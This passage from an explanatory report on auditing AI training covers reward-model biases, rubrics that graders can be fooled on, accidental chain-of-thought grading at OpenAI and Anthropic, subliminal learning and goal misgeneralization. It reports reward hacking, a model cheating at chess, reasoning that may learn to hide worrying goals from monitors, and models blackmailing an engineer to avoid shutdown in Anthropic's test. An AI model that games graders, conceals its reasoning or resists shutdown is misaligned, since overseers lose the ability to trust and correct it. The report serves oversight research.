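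A preference may also appear only for certain questions. Formatting an answer as a list raised the score by 2.30 points when users wanted a how-to guide, but by only 0.02 across a broad mix of questions. An auditor who tested only the broad mix would have concluded that lists didn't matter.

"Bias" here partly means disagreement with Claude, so some of the listed biases are not clearly faults. One of the ten that passed the final test was suggesting that a believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, which many people would consider good advice.

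In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models' preferences between responses with people's. They exaggerated one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and had three people judge each of 100 response pairs per feature. Across four reward models and three chatbots used as graders, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

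All four reward models were trained on the same public data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could search it for the source of the models' bias toward jargon. When only one of two answers in a training sample contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. An auditor would hardly have worried about so small a lead. But the jargon in the test answers was much heavier than in ordinary technical writing. One replaced "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" with "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Raters may like a little jargon and dislike a lot of it, while the reward models have learned only to give higher scores to answers with more of it.

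Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on rather than from raters' votes. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Meta's Llama favour words about agency, roughly a person's own power and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favour words about ties between people. The same difference already exists in the underlying language models. An audit of preference data therefore needs to record which model the developer started from.

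Repairs can improve a reward model or introduce new faults. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one, and reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that efforts to stop reward models favouring long answers can make them prefer short, wrong answers to correct ones. An auditor should repeat all the tests after a repair, including those that the old model passed.

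### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Developers usually check only whether the verdict matches a human's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider this test too weak and also measure "rationale consistency", the extent to which the model gives the same reasons as human experts.

They started with a public dataset in which experts had explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific points, and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. The model under test then had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and another language model matched them to the experts' points, giving each match a score s between 0 and 1. For one case,

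consistency = (highest total of s from one-to-one matching) / (number of expert points)

and a model's overall result is the average across cases. One-to-one matching prevents a model from earning credit for several points with a single broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better".

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that people should play in advance to relieve stress. The expert preferred response B to response A and made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags, and was too long, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and found three of the four points, so it scored 75%. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but scored 0%. It cited B's emojis and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, which it accepted without counting.

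It would be dangerous for a reward model to credit an answer's claim about its own length without checking it. During training, a chatbot could learn that writing "under 100 characters" earns as much reward as keeping to the limit. Testing the reward model's verdicts would not reveal the problem as long as the answers that claimed to be short usually were.

The best of 19 models had a consistency of only about 0.4. The test itself causes part of the shortfall, because a model limited to five reasons can match at most five of seven expert points, or 71%. It also gets no credit for a good reason that the expert didn't mention. Comparisons between models are more informative than the scores themselves. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower.

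Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that suggests an intention to mislead, which their experiment doesn't test for. Their measure also depends on what the model writes, so a high score shows that the model can name the relevant facts, but not that it used them to reach its verdict.

They also used the measure in training, multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a correct verdict with no matching reason received no reward. Consistency rose from 25% to 37%, but fell when they rewarded verdicts alone. Training a grader only to match people's verdicts can therefore make its reasons worse.

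### Whether a grader follows its criteria

Graders often score an answer on several criteria and then give an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested how much of the verdict the criteria explain. Their graders compared chatbots' answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The researchers then fitted

verdict = β₀ + β₁·(correctness) + β₂·(completeness) + … + β₅·(style) + error

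along with a more flexible version that allows curves and combinations of criteria. The share of the variation that the better of the two explains is the grader's "schematic adherence".

The published criteria left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's judgments unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was about 71% when it reasoned before answering and up to 90% when it didn't, so in the worst case the criteria explained very little about why one answer had beaten another.

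A formula with fixed weights may explain only part of the variation in a grader's verdicts even if the grader follows its instructions perfectly, because the instructions allowed graders to weigh the criteria differently for different subjects. Suppose a grader judges code only on correctness and poems only on style, the questions are split evenly between the two, and correctness and style scores are unrelated. The formula would then explain only half of the variation.

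But this works only if the scores for different criteria differ, and Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most of them. If scores for individual answers are that closely related, shifting weight from correctness to style barely changes the verdict, and the same grader would leave only about 4% unexplained. Different weights are therefore unlikely to account for figures such as 71% or 90%. The correlations are also a problem in themselves, because a grader whose marks for style and correctness nearly always rise together isn't measuring them separately.

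Neither problem is visible in the benchmark's final ranking, because the benchmark converts the verdicts into chess-style ratings, which make the criteria appear to explain almost all of the variation. The study covers only one benchmark and four graders, so other graders may do better, but any auditor with the individual scores could repeat the calculation.

### A rubric as a measuring instrument

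A grader can also follow its rubric and still reward a false answer. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the rubric asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers, and a fluent answer invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics.

Suppose a customer wants to return a laptop after 40 days. One answer congratulates her on being within the 60-day period and sets out three tidy steps. The other tells her that she is too late. A grader marks each quality out of 10 and takes the average (the marks are invented):

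| | Helpful | Factual | Clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, invented answer | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8.7 |
| Plain, correct answer | 5 | 10 | 8 | 7.7 |

The grader notices the error but takes off only four marks because most of the polished answer's other statements are true. This false answer wins unless its mark for facts is 3 or lower. The rubric doesn't specify what "factual" requires or whether good presentation can make up for a mistake.

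A better rubric might cap an answer's total score at 2 points if it states a rule that isn't in the shop's policy. The polished answer would then lose 2 to 7.7, as long as the grader has the policy. This leaves a new loophole, because an answer such as "return periods vary, so please check your receipt" avoids the cap by stating no false rule, but doesn't help the customer.

Roy and colleagues, who work at Amazon, treat the rubric and the grader together as a measuring instrument. The same grader with a different rubric is a different instrument, so reading the rubric alone isn't enough. They test four properties:

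- For structure, three models check whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, doesn't contradict itself, depends only on information the grader has, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies.
- Reliability is whether different graders agree, whether one grader gives the same verdict twice, and whether rewording the rubric changes the scores.
- Fit to preferences includes how often a grader with the rubric picks the answer that people preferred, in pairs that played no part in writing the rubric.
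- To test resistance to gaming, one model writes answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. If the grader gives such an answer at least 7 out of 10, a third model, which can't see the score, decides whether it really is a cheat.

The last test measures the Verified Fool Rate, the share of attacks that both score at least 7 and turn out to be cheats. The researchers made 500 attacks on each criterion. The table shows average results for rubrics produced by six automatic methods, including the researchers' own, in order of agreement between graders. Agreement is 1 if graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

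| Method | Agreement between graders | Verified Fool Rate | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, before repairs | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |

Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and was the easiest to fool. The laptop example shows how this can happen, since two graders who both scored the invented answer 8.7 would agree perfectly. These results show that agreement between raters, which companies often treat as a sign of quality, can't replace deliberately trying to fool the graders.

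Low agreement doesn't make a rubric safe either. Auto-Rubric was the hardest to game, but its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average. A rubric that seldom applies may seldom give any answer a high score, honest or not. To judge whether such a rubric resists cheating, an auditor would also need to know how often good answers reach a score of 7.

Roy and colleagues then tried two repairs on their own rubrics. The first was to rewrite criteria to close loopholes, for example by limiting the score or adding things not to reward. This reduced the Verified Fool Rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). The second was to drop criteria that distinguished between answers without favouring the one people preferred, which raised the share of preferences predicted from 65.0% to 68.6%. Both repairs helped, but more than a third of the attacks still succeeded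 after the first, and the grader's choice still differed from people's on almost a third of pairs after the second.

The fool rates are approximate because they rely on a model to classify answers as cheats. Human checkers confirmed 72.7% of the answers it had flagged. If that share applies both before and after the repair, the confirmed rates are about 34% before and 26% after. The rates could also be too low, because the model may have missed some cheats and a better attacker might have found more.

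### From public data to company pipelines

The methods of these audits transfer to a company's own pipeline much better than their numerical results do. LMArena's visitors vote for fun, without written guidelines, while the contractors in the leaked OpenAI project work from detailed guides that keep changing, so LMArena voters' dislike of refusals doesn't show that OpenAI's raters dislike them. HH came from a leading developer, but it dates from 2022, and its crowdworkers mostly relied on their own intuitions about harm.

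Most of the reward models in these studies are also small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A company may combine several rewards with automatic checks of correctness, so an invented detail that earns 2.52 extra points from Skywork's model might lose far more when a separate check finds it false. Outsiders can test a company's public chatbots as graders, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but only with their own instructions, and the company's internal grader may use a different model and rubric.

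The public results are still good evidence of what to test for. Quite different groups of raters preferred confident, well-formatted or flattering answers, and OpenAI's problem with flattery suggests that large companies can be affected too. An auditor could reasonably start with those features but expect the sizes of the effects to differ.

The methods require different records. Movva and colleagues' method requires the answers and the votes, but not the model, and it can't distinguish a contractor's own choice from one pasted in from a chatbot. Scoring controlled pairs requires only permission to send text to the reward model, so a company could keep its users' conversations private. Rationale consistency requires raters' written reasons, such as the critiques that contractors write for OpenAI's Project Lily. Schematic adherence requires the score for every criterion, so it can't be measured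 if a company keeps only the final verdict.

A company could run all of these tests itself and publish the results, but outsiders would have to trust that it had looked properly. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy checked their search by introducing biases and seeing whether it found them. An outside auditor could ask for the same test, using biases that she chooses and the company's team doesn't know.

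## Training runs that broke the developer's own rule on grading

The audits of public reward models tested how a grader scores an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a rule about what a grader may be shown, and in 2026 both disclosed that some of their training runs had accidentally broken it.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The rule is that a grader should score the answer without seeing the reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful as evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI had GPT-4o read a more advanced model's reasoning on coding tasks to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. GPT-4o was much better at spotting it than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

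The rule has a drawback, because a grader that sees the reasoning can sometimes judge an answer better. Suppose a model's reasoning includes a remark that it has no source for the dose of a medicine, but its answer states the dose with complete confidence. A grader that sees only the answer might give it 8 out of 10, and one that also sees the reasoning might give it 3. The 3 is fairer, but training on it discourages both the unsupported claim and the frank remark about it, and the model may learn to drop only the remark. Its reasoning would then look better but be less useful to anyone checking it.

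Written as a formula, the rule is that the reward R for an answer a must not depend on the chain of thought c that came before it:

R(a, c) = R(a, c′) for any c and c′

Developers can still read the reasoning and have other models search it for signs of trouble, but they can't use what they find to set rewards.

### What the two companies disclosed

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training has graded the chain of thought. OpenAI scanned past training runs with it and found that some graders had seen the chain of thought. OpenAI showed a draft of its report on the incident to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, before publication. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the report.

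The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete attempts at a training task. Redwood couldn't tell whether this was 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one part of it, so it cautiously assumed the larger amount.

Anthropic made its disclosures in stages. Its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview states that the company does not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some supervised fine-tuning examples, and a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.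 Redwood's review of the OpenAI incident applies the 8% figure to all three models, but Anthropic gave it only for Mythos Preview.

An earlier post, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, says that the error went unnoticed "for a long time". It doesn't give the number of months, but the error lasted through the training of at least three models. The post also lists two other incidents. In one, a separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. In the other, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority. A careful reader of the policy might have caught the problem with Opus 4, but not the later errors, which were in the code.

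In August Anthropic published new estimates, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The estimates, all lower bounds, are 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. The figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than in April because the new estimates count only exposed episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. The company admitted that it had found more leakage after believing it had removed almost every source. It aims to keep the share below 0.1% with new controls, Webull reports.

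### How hard the errors were to find

Redwood thinks that Anthropic could have found the main error by reading 100 random samples of the exact text that went into the reward calculation. It estimates that this would have taken a few hours when the error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that setting up a reliable process for catching such faults before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation, but the chance that all 100 samples would miss the error can be calculated as (1 − p)^100, where p is the share of inputs that contain the reasoning.

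| Model | Share exposed | Chance of finding it in 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April figure | 8% | over 99.9% |
| Mythos Preview, August figure | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, August figure | 0.2% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6, error near the end of training | under 0.01% | under 1% |

Redwood is right about Mythos Preview but probably too critical of Anthropic about Opus 4.6. Its post came out before the August figures, and at a rate of 0.2%, a sample of 100 would most likely have contained no cases.

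Redwood suspects that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that any of them could have made the mistake. If so, checking one input from every task environment would be better than random sampling, because it would find even a rare fault, as long as an affected environment made the same error every time. The inspector would also have to know that the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. Otherwise, an input that included it might just look thorough.

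Redwood suggests another test, which could be automated and run at scale. It changes the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the trajectory alone, and checks whether the reward changes. This tests the reward formula directly, but a grader that receives the reasoning and ignores it would pass. An auditor checking whether the company followed its rule therefore still has to look at the grader's inputs.

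### Whether the exposure did any harm at Anthropic

A grader that could see the reasoning may not have used it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Redwood's post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, argued that access to the reasoning would have made no difference in these areas, because only completion counts in an office task. Another reply pointed out that a reward model might well penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if it was only meant to judge completion.

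Anthropic's report mostly supports the reply. In some cases the code that received the reasoning included preference models, which score all the text they are given as a whole. The commenter's argument holds for a simple program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but not for a preference model.

In April Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. Its one reassuring result was that the model solved maths problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning, which suggests that the words meant what they appeared to mean, at least in maths. This doesn't test whether the model had become less likely to mention certain things, which is the expected effect of a grader's disapproval.

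By August, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic had come to believe that the leakage substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning. It based this on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a monitor tries to catch a model carrying out a secret second task. It saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in other respects. Mowshowitz adds that the damage is permanent for all future models, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. Later models would inherit the problem only to the extent that Anthropic trains them on text from the affected ones.

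### OpenAI's two lines of evidence

OpenAI concluded that its error had probably done little harm. It first tested whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores. A grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly agreed with each other. Any effect of the reasoning was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the prompt.

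OpenAI also measured the models' monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect particular things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments for measuring this. The monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found that the score was unaffected. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker. The grading error could have slightly lowered that model's score while something else in training raised it.

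### Why Redwood was mostly but not fully convinced

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI. It estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had on learning that the models' reasoning had been exposed to graders. The two tests rule out a large, obvious effect, which had been a real possibility, but there could still be an effect too small for either test to detect.

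Redwood thinks that two graders without access to the reasoning could plausibly disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ. If access changed another 1% of verdicts, the disagreement rate would be 4%. With 1,000 comparisons of each kind (an invented number), the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.6 percentage points, too large to detect the extra 1%. With 10,000 of each, the margin would be about 0.5 points, small enough to detect it. Detecting an effect of 0.1% would take more than 200,000 of each, and even then the choice of prompts could easily shift the result by more than 0.1 points.

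Such small effects might not matter in a small training run. But Redwood guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training could have involved ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories and the reasoning changed 1% of its verdicts, the affected text would come to

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood believes that even this fraction may be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability has used. Little existing research can therefore show that the amount was safe.

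An effect could also be concentrated in a few cases. In Redwood's example, a model's reasoning mentions a worrying goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marks down only those. That is 0.0015% of all trajectories (the review says 0.015%, apparently by mistake). The model might gradually stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind. Even then, it expects the reasoning would still usually reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals.

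OpenAI had anticipated part of this objection. It ran several experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning, and in all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had in any released model. The properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood finds the evidence compelling for those properties but points out that others may change faster. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with rare remarks about a model's goals.

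Reading the stored transcripts could also help. If 0.1% of the transcripts from early in training contained such a remark, a random sample of 3,000 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample from the end of training could show whether the remarks had disappeared. OpenAI's staff may already have read enough to rule this out. They told Redwood that they thought its example was unlikely but that they could not share their reasons.

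### How far the verdict depends on trust

Redwood reviewed a report that OpenAI had written about the training records, but did not have the records themselves. Redwood struggled with the first draft of its review because important information was missing. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. It did not publish the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood considers this the most important fact missing from the report.

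Redwood therefore describes three ways to read the evidence. If readers assume that everything OpenAI left out would support its conclusion, the report looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims made without evidence, it looks somewhat weaker, which is closest to Redwood's own view. If they assume that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade them, Redwood finds the report "absolutely not convincing".

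An auditor would normally take the third reading. Redwood has no particular reason to think OpenAI was selective, and OpenAI did disclose an embarrassing error that outsiders could not have found. But an auditor who has to take the scale of the training on trust can't tell whether the exposure was large or small in absolute terms. The same problem applies to Anthropic's target of 0.1%, since 0.1% of a huge run could be more training than 8% of a small one.

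### Why an auditor needs the run records

Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised the company for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. Redwood cited published excerpts in which an older model, o3, openly described its intention to misbehave, and had heard that OpenAI's staff were working hard to protect the reasoning. Both observations may well have been accurate, but they could not show what a particular grader had received during the training of GPT-5.4.

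An auditor who read only the policies would have reached the same favourable conclusion. The rule was sound, and most of the training followed it. To find the exceptions, she would have needed the exact input to each grader, stored with its score and the version of the code that produced it, and a record of which episodes the company trained on. To measure the effects, she would also have needed saved versions of the model from before and after the exposure, the total amount of training, and permission to run the graders again. A confidentiality agreement could cover the commercially sensitive parts, and in some cases the law may give her a right to ask for this access.

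As with the goblins, her records would have to cover earlier models as well as the one under audit. A model whose graders never saw any reasoning could still have learned from the outputs of one whose graders did.

Reasoning can also become less informative even when every grader follows the rule. Redwood points out that rewards for answers can affect the reasoning too, and suspects that this spillover may matter more than the small share of accidental grading. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up, partly because stronger models can do more without writing anything down. If the next model's monitorability score falls, an auditor will need the grader inputs to tell whether someone broke the rule again or the model needed to write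 less.

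## Experiments in which the training records look sound and the model does not

OpenAI and Anthropic could have caught their grading errors by checking what the graders received. But a training pipeline can follow every rule, with a correct reward and clean data, and still produce a model with a misaligned objective. The model may learn something outside the specification that earned the same reward or accompanied the rewarded behavior. Several experiments have deliberately produced this result, and they are the best evidence against relying on process audits alone.

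### A love of owls in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nature published their study in 2026, according to Hughes in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls."
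2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They take a fresh copy of the same original model, the student, and fine-tune it on the remaining lists without the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

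The student often names the teacher's animal. When that animal was the cat, one student model that Feng and colleagues trained on about 25,800 lists named it 87% of the time. An auditor who read every list would find no mention of cats.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, cite earlier experiments that transferred sycophancy in a similar way, so the effect can involve judgements about information as well as preferences about animals. Their own experiments tested more complex traits. In one, they trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the answers counted correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. A control student, whose training data differed only in that the original model had written the answers, scored 26.6%.

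In another experiment, the teacher played a chess game that it could win only by cheating. The researchers made it cheat by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, a technique called steering. They then trained students on 100,000 of its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't in itself make a model cheat. The training data for the cheating teacher's students also included the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position, so an auditor of such a pipeline would need those probabilities as well as the text.

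### Why a shared starting point matters

An invented model with two parameters, u and v, shows how a trait can spread through unrelated data. Both parameters start at 0. The model's liking for owls is u, and the numbers it writes depend on u + v. Training one copy, the teacher, to love owls raises u to 1, and so u + v to 1. A second copy, the student, starts from the original model and learns only to match the teacher's numbers, so it has to raise u + v to 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both parameters equally and stops at u = 0.5 and v = 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's liking for owls.

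Suppose the same teacher has a student with a different design, whose numbers depend on v − u instead of u + v. This student can produce the teacher's numbers only if v − u rises from 0 to 1. Gradient descent moves u to −0.5 and v to 0.5, which lowers the student's preference for owls.

For a teacher and student that share a design and a starting point, Cloud and colleagues proved in general that one small training step passes on some of the teacher's change. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's parameters. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the parameters into changes in the outputs on the student's data. If the student minimises the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size, and

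(student's step) · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves at least slightly towards the teacher, whatever the data is about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps go the same way. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. A teacher learned to recognise digits, and a student with the same initial parameters was trained only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% from guessing.

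Kitkana and Arora then removed the component of each training step that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. This strongly supports the explanation, at least for a tiny network. The method is less useful as a remedy, because a developer would have to know which trait to block.

Experiments with language models mostly confirm that transfer requires the teacher and student to have a common origin. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron, a different model, on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task. But Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models, so using an unrelated teacher greatly reduces the risk but may not eliminate it.

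### One dataset, two results

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the parameters.

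Feng and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. On the same 25,800 lists from the cat-loving teacher, the student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also produced strong transfer. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest preference without making the student incoherent, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

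An auditor therefore can't certify a dataset as safe without knowing how the developer will train on it. A common precaution, adding a penalty that keeps a fine-tuned model close to the original, made the transfer stronger in these experiments.

Tests of the finished student model can also miss the trait. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Many of the student models in Feng and colleagues' study gave "Qwen", their own name, as their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

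### Records that would still help

As in the goblin investigation, the most useful record is the origin of each training example. In this case, the record should also show which original model the teacher came from and how its developers had trained or steered it. The owl-loving teacher's system prompt alone would reveal the trait. An auditor couldn't find the trait by searching the training examples for a word, as OpenAI could with goblins, because the examples contain only numbers.

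If nobody knows that the teacher has a bad trait, an auditor can still use a record of origin to identify the model to test. Testing the teacher is often easier than testing the student, because the teacher tends to show the trait more strongly. The chess teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game, so an auditor would have needed to watch only a few.

An auditor who suspects a particular trait could also test the data with the original model. As Feng and colleagues explain, the teacher's lists are on average more probable with the biasing prompt than without it. For each list, the auditor could calculate

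log P(list, given the suspected prompt) − log P(list, without it)

and compare the average with that for lists from an ordinary model. This would cost little, but she would have to guess a prompt close to the real one.

The records should also include any processing of the data after the teacher wrote it. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), even shuffling the numbers in the teacher's answers destroys the signal. Shuffling is an easy precaution when the answers are random numbers, but it would ruin a medical answer written in words.

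### The coin at the end of the level

In subliminal learning, nobody can see the trait in the data. In an earlier set of experiments, models learned the wrong objective from data in which the problem was plainly visible.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

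Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward, from the behavioural objective, which is the goal the agent appears to pursue. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that all the feedback during training was correct, so the failure does not come from a badly written reward. The agent also keeps its skills, so it can do more damage with the wrong goal than an agent that fails in the ordinary way, by getting stuck or moving at random in an unfamiliar level.

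Even in a test with moved coins, someone who looked only at the score could mistake it for partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repetition of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent often collected the coin only because it was on the way.

An auditor would have found nothing wrong in the reward code, but a list of coin positions would have shown her that two objectives fitted the training equally well. The 2018 paper states where the coin is. Unlike rewards that lead to the same behaviour in every environment, these two objectives lead to different behaviour once someone builds a level with the coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

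Inspecting the levels still could not have revealed which objective the agent would learn. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favoured colour over shape.

Examining the CoinRun agent's internals might not have settled the matter either. One component, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An auditor relying on the critic's estimates might therefore have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

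Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar failure in language models. They rewarded correct answers to multiple-choice maths questions, but always put the correct answer at option A. On a test with shuffled options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% right without the biased training. Some models still solved the problem correctly in their written reasoning and then picked A anyway. A grader with this fault could reason soundly about two answers and still prefer whichever came first.

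Some larger models mostly resisted the bias, so an auditor could not have predicted the result from the training data alone. Counting the correct letters would still have given a clear warning, because they were all A's. Further training on shuffled questions repaired some models but not others, and two versions of a small model still chose A on about 84% of unrelated questions afterward. An auditor who saw only the records of this further training would have found a correct reward and balanced data.

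### Good examples and what they teach

Anthropic encountered a version of this problem when it tried to correct a fault in its own models. Its agentic misalignment test puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, mostly by having it imitate good responses.

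The researchers first wrote dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on responses in which the assistant refused to misbehave. About 10,000 of these examples reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

A dataset about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced the same improvement. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits.

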